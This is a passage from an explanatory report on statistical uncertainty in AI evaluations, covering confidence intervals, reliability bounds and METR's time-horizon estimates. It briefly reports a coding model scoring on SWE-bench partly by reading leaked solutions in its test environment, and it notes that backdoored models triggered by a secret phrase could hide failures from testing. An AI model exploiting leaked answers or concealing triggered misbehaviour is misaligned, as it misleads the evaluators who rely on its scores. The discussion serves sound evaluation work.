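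| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems. A small gain doesn't always mean a model has reached its limit. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the largest budget, which was not much above the typical one. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the typical budget. McFadyen and colleagues attribute weak gains to their particular set-up and don't rule out larger gains with other tools or another way of using the budget.

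Budgets can also distort comparisons, because newer models usually gained more from the extra tokens. For cybersecurity, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models could complete with 80% reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, though errors in the human times add further uncertainty. AISI concludes that if a model is still improving when the budget runs out, its score is a lower bound on its capability.

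This conclusion follows from defining "capability" here as the model's success rate under the best possible conditions. The rate under any particular conditions cannot be higher than that, so a genuine success shows that the capability exists. However many times the model fails, the upper limit remains 100%, because the model might succeed under conditions that were not tried.

Evaluators still have to check that a success is genuine. The Decoder reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder scored well on SWE-bench partly because the test environment accidentally contained later versions of the code, and the model read the solutions in them. A success can also be luck. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task will solve it at least once in five attempts 41% of the time, but at least twice only 8% of the time, so McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only after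 two successes.

The highest of several scores needs similar caution, because random error probably raised it. An evaluator can correct for this by rerunning the winning set-up on fresh tasks.

Scores also depend on how the evaluator counts repeated answers. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, so a larger budget could never lower a score. In half of the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Someone who doesn't know the right answer could not provide this feedback or pick the correct submission from several. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission from the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most tests. Giving credit for any correct submission is a reasonable way to measure what a model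 can achieve with a reliable way to check its work, but it overstates what an ordinary user would get.

### Effects to bound, model or disclose

An evaluator can calculate a worst-case bound only if something limits the size of the error. To model an effect as random, the evaluator needs a defined population of conditions and several draws from it. An evaluator who can do neither can only disclose the conditions.

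| Effect | Treatment | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing results | Bound | The number of tasks without a score |
| Wrong answer keys or faulty tests | Bound | An audit that limits the share of wrong verdicts |
| Wording of prompts and questions | Model as random | Several versions from a stated population |
| AI-grader error | Correct, or model as random | Human-checked answers for each model, or several graders |
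| Agent software and budget | Disclose | Software version, budget, and scores at several budgets |
| Test material seen in training | Disclose | Results of any checks for memorised solutions |

An evaluator who checks every verdict can put a firm limit on the error from wrong answer keys. Checking a random sample gives only an estimate of the error rate, with its own confidence interval, so the resulting range for the score holds with a stated probability and is not a strict worst-case bound.

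Jo and Wilson treat wording as random by generating several versions of each question and averaging over them. This removes the bias of the original wording if the new versions resemble how people would naturally ask the question. One prompt is not enough because it doesn't show how much prompts differ.

How to treat graders depends on the target quantity. Anand treats them as a sample from a larger set of possible graders, so the uncertainty covers graders outside the study. Messing argues that evaluators usually choose their graders deliberately and don't want to generalise to others. Evaluators would then report the differences between graders alongside the score. Both approaches are valid, but readers need to know which one produced the interval.

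An evaluator cannot sample from next year's agent software, and there is no known limit on how much that software will improve a score. Scores at several budgets at least show whether the model was still improving at the largest budget tested.

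## What a finite test can guarantee

Some statistical limits fall between a worst-case bound, which needs an established limit on the error, and the usual confidence interval, which relies on an approximation. They contain the target quantity in at least a stated share of repeated tests, such as 95%, whatever the true success rate and the number of tasks. They can still miss it, so they are not worst-case bounds, but the evaluator doesn't have to assume that the sample is large enough for a bell curve to fit.

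That assumption can fail even with hundreds of trials. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, consider a process that fails 0.5% of the time. The simple 95% interval contains the true failure rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all tests. For these tests, the interval's upper limit is about 2.96/n, which just reaches 0.5% at 591 trials and just misses it at 592.

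### Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose n tasks have independent scores, each between 0 and 1. If x̄ is the average score and θ is its expected value, then for any t > 0,

probability that |x̄ − θ| ≥ t is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²).

This is a special case of a result in Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963). The general version, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states in full, lets each score have its own range. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). For the 140 tasks solved out of 200, t is 9.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from 60.4% to 79.6%.

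The proof takes three steps:

1. For any s > 0, the quantity exp(sn(x̄ − θ)) is at least exp(snt) whenever x̄ − θ ≥ t. The probability of such an error is therefore at most the mean of exp(sn(x̄ − θ)) divided by exp(snt).
2. Because the scores are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, one per task. A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4, and this limits each factor to at most exp(s²/8).
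3. The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − nst). This is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Errors in the other direction have the same limit, which accounts for the factor of 2.

The ± 9.6 interval is about 50% wider than the ± 6.4 from the normal approximation, for two reasons. First, the inequality assumes the largest possible variance, 0.25, instead of the running example's 0.21, which alone would widen the interval to ± 6.9. Second, it uses a multiplier of 2.72 instead of 1.96, because it has to cover every distribution of scores in the range. An evaluator would need about 458 tasks to narrow this interval to ± 6.4.

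The inequality needs very few assumptions. Tasks may differ in difficulty, and graders may give partial credit. The inequality also works for grouped tasks. If the 200 tasks are five questions on each of 40 independently chosen documents, the evaluator can treat each document's average as one score. With n = 40, the interval is ± 21.5 points, which is very wide but holds however strongly the answers within a document are correlated.

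Raising the confidence level widens the interval comparatively little. For 200 tasks, reducing the chance of a miss from 5% to one in a billion widens the interval from ± 9.6 to ± 23.1 points.

Bentkus (2004) reports in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995. For right-or-wrong scores, however, an interval narrower than Hoeffding's with the same guarantee has existed since the 1930s.

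### The Clopper–Pearson interval

*The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) calculates limits directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of successes when independent trials share one success rate. If a model solves 140 of 200 tasks, the lower limit is 63.1%, the success rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of solving 140 or more. The upper limit is 76.3%, the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of solving 140 or fewer.

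The coverage is guaranteed whatever the true rate θ is. The lower limit is above θ only if the model solves so many tasks that the probability of solving at least that many is below 2.5% at rate θ. The total probability of all such results is at most 2.5%. The same argument applies to the upper limit, so the interval misses θ at most 5% of the time.

The model can only solve a whole number of tasks, so the probability that the Clopper–Pearson interval misses the true rate is usually less than 5%. With 20 tasks and a true rate of 95%, its coverage is 98%, compared with about 92% for the Wilson interval. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and consider it a poor choice in practice unless a strict guarantee is required. Even then, they say, better exact methods are available.

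In the running example, the exact interval is only slightly wider than necessary. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, shows that it is wider than the usual approximation by about 1/n on average. The difference in total width is half a percentage point for 200 tasks, which about 16 more tasks would offset, and five points for 20 tasks. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals.

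The table compares the methods at 95% confidence, with limits cut off at 100% for Hoeffding's inequality. Both guarantees require independent tasks.

| Method | 140 of 200 | 198 of 200 | 200 of 200 | Coverage of at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 63.6% to 76.4% | 97.6% to 100.4% | 100% to 100% | Not guaranteed |
| Clopper–Pearson | 63.1% to 76.3% | 96.4% to 99.9% | 98.2% to 100% | Guaranteed for right-or-wrong scores |
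| Hoeffding | 60.4% to 79.6% | 89.4% to 100% | 90.4% to 100% | Guaranteed for any scores from 0 to 1 |

Hoeffding's inequality is loosest for scores near 100%, because it assumes the same large variance at every score. Clopper–Pearson is therefore a better choice for right-or-wrong results, especially when failures are rare.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a system has run 300 times without a failure. If its failure rate is r and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%. For n trials,

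(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 300 trials the rule gives 1%, close to the exact one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.99%. The two-sided version allows only a 2.5% chance that the upper limit falls below the true rate, so that limit is higher, at about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 trials.

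One failure in 300 trials raises the one-sided limit to about 1.6%. An evaluator who allows for one failure has to plan for 473 trials to bring the limit back below 1%.

A system that fails 1% of trials will get through a 300-trial test without a failure about 4.9% of the time. If a developer tests 20 such systems, about one will probably pass.

The guarantee also assumes that the evaluator chose the number of trials in advance. Suppose someone keeps testing until the system has 300 successes in a row, and then reports only those 300. A system with a 1% failure rate will eventually reach such a streak, after about 1,900 trials on average. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) therefore uses confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval for each number of trials, and with the stated probability, all of these intervals contain the true rate. The evaluator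 can then check the results and stop at any time, but the intervals are somewhat wider.

An evaluator can also fix the stopping rule in advance. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (Jie Wang, 2026) applies a classical sequential test to AI systems. The evaluator chooses a target success rate and a lower rate that would be unacceptable. Each correct answer adds to the evidence for the target, each wrong answer subtracts from it, and testing stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. The table shows Wang's upper bound on the average number of tasks needed to test a system that meets an 80% target.

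| Unacceptable rate | Chance of a wrong verdict | Tasks needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | At most 158 |
| 70% | 0.1% | At most 311 |
| 75% | 5% | At most 555 |

Making a wrong verdict 50 times less likely only doubles the bound, while halving the gap between the two rates more than triples it. In general, the bound grows with the logarithm of the required confidence and with the inverse square of the gap. The test does not guarantee anything about the verdict for systems whose true rate lies inside the gap.

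### One failure in a billion

By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, and 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. For one in a billion, Ray and Thakkar calculate that a program must run 3 billion times without failing. At one run per second, this would take 95 years.

They reduce the number by proving part of the program correct. Suppose a proof covers every input except those in a region that a share w of real inputs fall into. The overall failure rate is then w times the failure rate inside the region. To show that the overall rate is below τ, the evaluator only has to show that the rate inside the region is below τ/w, which takes

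3w/τ trials without a failure, all drawn from that region.

| Share of inputs left unproved | Trials for a limit of one in a billion |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| One in a thousand | 3 million |
| One in a million | 3,000 |
| One in a billion or less | None |

These figures are calculations for fixed numbers of trials. Confidence sequences would raise them by a small factor.

In one of the paper's examples, a safety monitor reads a number that is usually small. It returns "safe" for every number below 50, which an automated theorem prover can establish in one query. These numbers make up 99.43% of inputs. The rest of the code contains a condition that the prover cannot analyse, so the evaluator samples only there.

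Ray and Thakkar built a tool, DiSE, that decides at each step whether to prove or to sample. Its reported uncertainty is a statistical margin for the regions it has sampled plus the full weight of any region it has neither sampled nor proved. The second term is a worst-case bound, like the one for missing results, because every input in such a region might fail or none might.

On 126 programs from a public collection, DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59, and exhaustive symbolic analysis found it for 51. Pure sampling never gave an exact answer, but its median interval was narrower (± 0.05 points, compared with ± 0.30 for DiSE). The comparison somewhat favors sampling, because it used Wilson intervals, which do not guarantee their coverage. Many of the other programs in the original collection of 601 used features that the tool does not support or ran past the time limit.

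The method works on short programs that do arithmetic with whole numbers, so it cannot be applied directly to a large language model, but it could help with the software around one. If ordinary, provably correct code handles 999 of every 1,000 requests and passes the other one to a model, the evaluator needs only a thousandth as many trials, all on requests that reach the model.

### When some tasks can stand in for others

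The limits so far apply to one population of tasks, but people often want to know how a model will do in several settings, such as different industries or languages. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They assume that the evaluator knows exactly which tasks belong to the family and can observe only the model's graded answers.

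They first consider m settings, each with its own mix of tasks, where the evaluator wants to estimate the model's average score in every setting to within ε. If the settings have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow in proportion to m/ε², which is about what testing each setting separately would take. Finding only the worst score is no easier, because any of the settings could have it.

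When settings overlap, the same tests can serve several of them. The evaluator draws tasks from one shared mix and, for each setting, multiplies every result by

weight = how common the task is in that setting / how common it is in the shared mix.

The weighted average has the right expected value for each setting, but large weights make it less precise. The mean squared weight measures the loss. Wu and colleagues write this mean as 1 + V for the setting where it is largest, with the shared mix chosen to make it as small as possible. They prove that a number of tests proportional to

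(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

is enough to get all m scores right to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Suppose one group of users sends 80% spreadsheet tasks and 20% writing tasks, and another group does the reverse. A shared test with equal numbers of both has weights of 1.6 and 0.4, so 1 + V = (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36. A shared test of 200 tasks is roughly as informative about each group as 147 tasks of its own. Adding more groups with proportions between these two does not increase V. If the groups had no tasks in common, 1 + V would equal the number of groups, and sharing would not reduce the total number of tasks needed.

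The paper also proves that these testing requirements are largely unavoidable. For an evaluator who draws tasks independently from a fixed mix, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to V/ε², provided no setting relies too heavily on tasks that are very rare in the test. It is not known whether this holds without that condition. The number of tests must also grow somewhat with the logarithm of m, even when V is small.

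A further theorem covers infinitely many settings, provided that each is close to some setting on a finite list. Two settings are close if they give any set of tasks nearly the same probability. A model's average scores in two close settings cannot differ by much, so testing the model in the listed settings is enough.

All of these theorems hold regardless of how the model works. The evaluator does need to know how common each task is in each setting, but can usually only estimate this for real users.

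### Capabilities that must hold without exception

Some claims are about every task, not the average over tasks. For example, "The model can add" might mean that it adds any two numbers correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that testing alone cannot establish such claims for models in general.

Their theorem treats the model as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates, that either succeeds or fails on each string of n bits. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs. The evaluator makes T tests and wants to know the number of failing inputs to within M. If

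T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ/4,

no method can do this with a success probability of 2/3 for every circuit above a modest minimum size. The result holds for large enough n, and it includes methods that choose each test in light of earlier answers.

The proof compares a perfect model with one that fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs in a random place. Such a block needs only a small circuit. The tests hit the block with probability at most 1/4. When they miss it, the evaluator sees the same answers from both models, and no estimate is within M of both failure counts, 0 and 2M + 1. If each model is equally likely, the evaluator is wrong at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time, which is more than the permitted 1/3.

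When M = 0, the evaluator has to distinguish a perfect model from one that fails on a single input, and testing a quarter of all inputs is not enough.

There are 10²⁰ ways to choose two whole numbers of up to ten digits. If a model adds a billion random pairs correctly, then by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is three in a billion. That is excellent for someone who adds random pairs, but it still allows up to 300 billion wrong sums among all possible pairs.

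The theorem is about the worst model in a broad class, and real models may be easier to test. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the evaluator knows that the model computes a parity function, which outputs whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests.

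That conclusion depends on knowing that the model computes some parity function, which the 20 tests cannot show. Similarly, someone who infers from a few thousand correct sums that a language model has learned addition is assuming that its errors would be spread out or follow a pattern the tests could reveal. That assumption is often reasonable, but it is least safe when someone may have hidden a failure on purpose, for example by training the model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase. Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results for neural networks but have not proved them.

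### When the inputs change

Guaranteed coverage applies only to the population that the evaluator sampled. In the running example, suppose again that 20 of the 200 tasks involve spreadsheets and that the model fails all of them. It solves 140 of the other 180, or 78%. If spreadsheet tasks later make up half of what users send, the model's success rate will fall to about 39%, far below even the Hoeffding interval. This can happen although the model has not changed and the interval was valid for the original mix of tasks.

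An evaluator who can limit the change can keep a weaker guarantee. Take a system with no failures in 300 trials and an upper limit of 1%:

- **Familiar inputs in new proportions.** If no kind of input becomes more than five times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise at most fivefold, so the limit becomes 5%.
- **New kinds of input.** If 5% of inputs are of kinds that the test never included and the rest are distributed as before, the limit becomes 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. More tests on the old kinds cannot bring it below 5%, because every new input might fail.

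Both limits combine a statistical result with a worst-case assumption about the change. Without such an assumption, the evaluator has to draw a fresh sample from the current inputs.

A proof is less fragile because it shows that the safety monitor's answer is correct for every number below 50, however often such numbers occur. But if half of all inputs were 50 or higher, the unproved share would rise from 0.57% to 50%. Ray and Thakkar assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of inputs exactly and leave the uncertainty from estimating it to future work.

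In the extreme case, a hostile user who searches for inputs that make a model fail, and then sends only those, can push the failure rate to 100% even if only one in a billion ordinary inputs causes a failure.

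## METR's time-horizon intervals and how they were read

METR, a nonprofit, measures AI models by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a person. Forecasters, investors and journalists closely follow its chart of these estimates, each of which has a 95% interval. METR computes the intervals by resampling its own tasks, and unlike the limits from Hoeffding's inequality, they have no guaranteed coverage. For some recent models, the upper end has been more than ten times the lower end.

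### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a March 2026 study by METR describe the calculation:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
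2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results: probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2.
3. A computer randomly redraws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. Some appear several times in the new set and others not at all. METR refits the curve to many such sets, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval.

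Redrawing whole families allows for the grouping of tasks.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length equals its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite, and more attempts at the same tasks would not change that.

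### Why the upper end is so loose

METR reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval extends 3 hours below the estimate and more than 15 hours above it.

Part of this lopsidedness comes from the scale. The curve depends on the ratio t/h, so errors multiply the horizon instead of adding to it. The lower end is the estimate divided by 2.65. If the interval were symmetric on this scale, the upper end would be the estimate times 2.65, or 12 hours 46 minutes.

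The other seven or eight hours reflect a shortage of hard tasks. To set an upper bound on the horizon, METR needs long tasks that the model fails, and its suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. If a redrawn set leaves out most of the failures, the fitted curve stays high for long tasks and crosses 50% at a much longer task length. The lower end of the interval is more certain because the suite has many shorter tasks, which Opus 4.5 mostly solved.

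Adding more short tasks would not narrow the interval. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the interval's width depends mostly on tasks of the lengths at which a model succeeds about half the time.

The curves of recent models are also shallow, so a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.6. At that slope, raising the success rate on long tasks from 50% to 56% multiplies the horizon by 1.5. The sampling error in the 200-task running example is roughly six points. With 31 tasks, it is about 18 points, which changes the horizon by a factor of about 3.4 in either direction.

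### More tasks and stronger models

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. The table shows some of the old and new estimates in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. The old interval for Opus 4.5 differs slightly from the one METR first reported.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change in estimate |
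|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |

The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Most new estimates were inside the old intervals, although the one for this version of GPT-4 was just below its old interval. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which changes the quantity being estimated, and an interval from the old tasks does not account for that change.

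The improvement did not last, because the next models solved many of the long tasks too. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made all the curves too shallow. The estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the upper end is an extrapolation to more than twice that length.

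The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's Joel Becker told him adding or removing one task could have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

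*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks provide more data for fitting the upper end of the curve. But because the tasks have changed again, any difference between horizons from the old and new suites reflects the new tasks as well as AI progress.

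### Errors outside the interval

Every redrawn set uses the same human times and the same type of curve. An error in either systematically affects every refit, so the spread of the refits cannot show it.

METR's March 2026 study tested how much such choices matter by analysing the same results in other ways. The effects were largest for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite.

| Analysis | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
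|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes treated as solved | About 9 h |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks paradoxical because better results on very short tasks give a shorter horizon. The fitted curve predicts near-certain success on those tasks, so even a few failures there make it shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

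Using the same slope for every model also predicted results on left-out task families better than the published method did, which is a good reason to take the figure of 8 hours 20 minutes seriously.

The drop for private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better on four of them than Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

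Human task times are very noisy. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the times, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to zero noise. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

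METR concluded that reasonable analysis choices generally leave the estimate inside the published interval, and that the selection of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty. However, a different analysis would have its own interval around its own estimate, so the published interval does not account for these choices merely by containing the new estimates. The two changes combined in the last row of the table lower the estimate to almost exactly the published lower limit of 5.3 hours.

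For weaker models, the choice of curve can matter even more than the selection of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve estimated from the data. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Some of the new estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The new curves also predicted results on held-out task families better than a version of METR's method with one slope for all models.

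*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) separates independent errors in the human times from shared ones. Allowing for the uncertainty in each task's human time widened the intervals by only 14%, because errors that differ from task to task partly cancel.

An error shared by all of METR's human testers does not cancel. If they were all unusually slow or unusually fast, by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.5 on the new suite, 5 hours 20 minutes would become either 2 hours 19 minutes or 12 hours 16 minutes, a range wider than the sampling interval. Colclough's method adds the systematic limits to the random error. Here that would mean dividing the lower end of the sampling interval by 2.3 and multiplying the upper end by 2.3, which gives about 1 hour 14 minutes to 28 hours. This is still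 not a worst-case bound, because 2.3 is a typical difference between people rather than a limit.

At least one of the omitted errors makes horizons too short. METR excludes failed attempts from its human times because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Why growth rates are steadier than levels

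In ErnestScribbler's check, the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, including the ones that changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Suppose two models released D days apart have horizons h₁ and h₂. Then

doubling time = D / log₂(h₂/h₁).

If every human time is 2.3 times too long, both horizons are 2.3 times too long, and the error cancels in the ratio.

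Even an error in only one horizon has little effect on the doubling time measured over a long period. Horizons grew from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 to more than 5 hours for Opus 4.5, or about 13 doublings. If the figure for Opus 4.5 were twice the true value, there would have been 12 doublings, and the doubling time would be only about 8% longer. In a METR post, one of the original paper's main authors similarly argues that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the trend, and that the long-run slope matters more than any model's exact horizon.

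Estimates of recent growth are less certain than the long-run estimate. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. A shorter period contains fewer doublings, so an error in each model's time horizon has a larger effect on the estimated growth rate.

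Errors that grow with task length would not cancel either. METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so consistently misjudging those times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The doubling time could also change if METR's more skilled workers had attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether they had, and asked METR for the data.

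A steady doubling time does not mean that ability grows in equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but they consider the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because of the flat stretch in difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. The trend is therefore good evidence about horizons on METR's tasks, but weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving in general.

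### How people used the estimates

The chart reached a much larger audience than most evaluation results. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research for policymakers. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off. After the first estimate for Opus 4.6, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the mood had gone "from feverish to panicked".

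Readers often used the estimate without the interval. When METR published its result for GPT-5, the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed the model at 2 hours 17 minutes, ahead of Grok 4 at 1 hour 50 minutes and o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes. Each model's interval contains all three estimates. The ranking could still be right, because the models attempted the same tasks, and a paired comparison is more precise than comparing separate intervals. METR's post says that errors in comparisons are somewhat smaller, but that it still makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

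Others gave the interval but misunderstood it. The 6-to-98-hour range for Opus 4.6 shows how much the estimate would change with a different selection of tasks, but Aigazine, a news site, presented it as a sign of how variable sustained AI work can be.

*Chart of the Week*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, made a more basic mistake by describing the horizon as the time AI systems can work before they start making mistakes. METR explicitly rejects this reading on its page. The hours measure how long a person would need for the tasks, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster.

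Some readers used both figures. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecasts were much too conservative, but gave the full interval and warned against taking the number literally. The lower limit of 5.3 hours is about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the interval supports some improvement but leaves its size very uncertain. Lee similarly concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

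METR's staff repeatedly warned that their time-horizon measurements were noisy. David Rein wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In METR's post, the author had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### Objections and replies

Some critics blamed METR's presentation. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* called the chart misleading because it cut off the upper part of the interval for Opus 4.6. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis praised most of the original technical report but complained that METR's blog and tweets had left out its qualifications. METR's later posts and the notice about measurements above 16 hours answer part of this complaint, but they appeared after the chart had spread.

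Marcus also objected to the 50% success level. In May 2026, commentators worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the existing tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% or 95% success. METR does publish 80% horizons, which are much shorter and fall where the suite has more tasks. But its curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon depends partly on results at other task lengths, and the March study found that other reasonable curves could double it. METR estimates in its post that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. Marcus is right that a 50% horizon doesn't show what people can safely delegate, but METR's current tasks cannot measure 99% reliability.

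In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR concedes in its post that its tasks are tidier than real work, that few of them were timed with several people, and that top engineers would be faster. It replies that random errors in the human times had little effect on the trend. This is a good defence of the growth rate on METR's tasks, but it doesn't show that the same horizons apply to ordinary jobs.

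Data from AI companies suggest that they do not. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

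METR had already warned that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. Its human testers also lack the background knowledge of a company's own staff, so they take longer on similar work. Part of the gap therefore comes from measuring task length differently. The rest comes from a difference in what is being estimated, which METR could not remove by narrowing the interval.

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

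## Experiments on how people read intervals and error bars

Readers of METR's chart ignored its intervals or misunderstood what they represented. Scientists, doctors and members of the public have made similar mistakes in surveys and experiments, most of which used examples from medicine, psychology or invented games.

### Overlapping error bars

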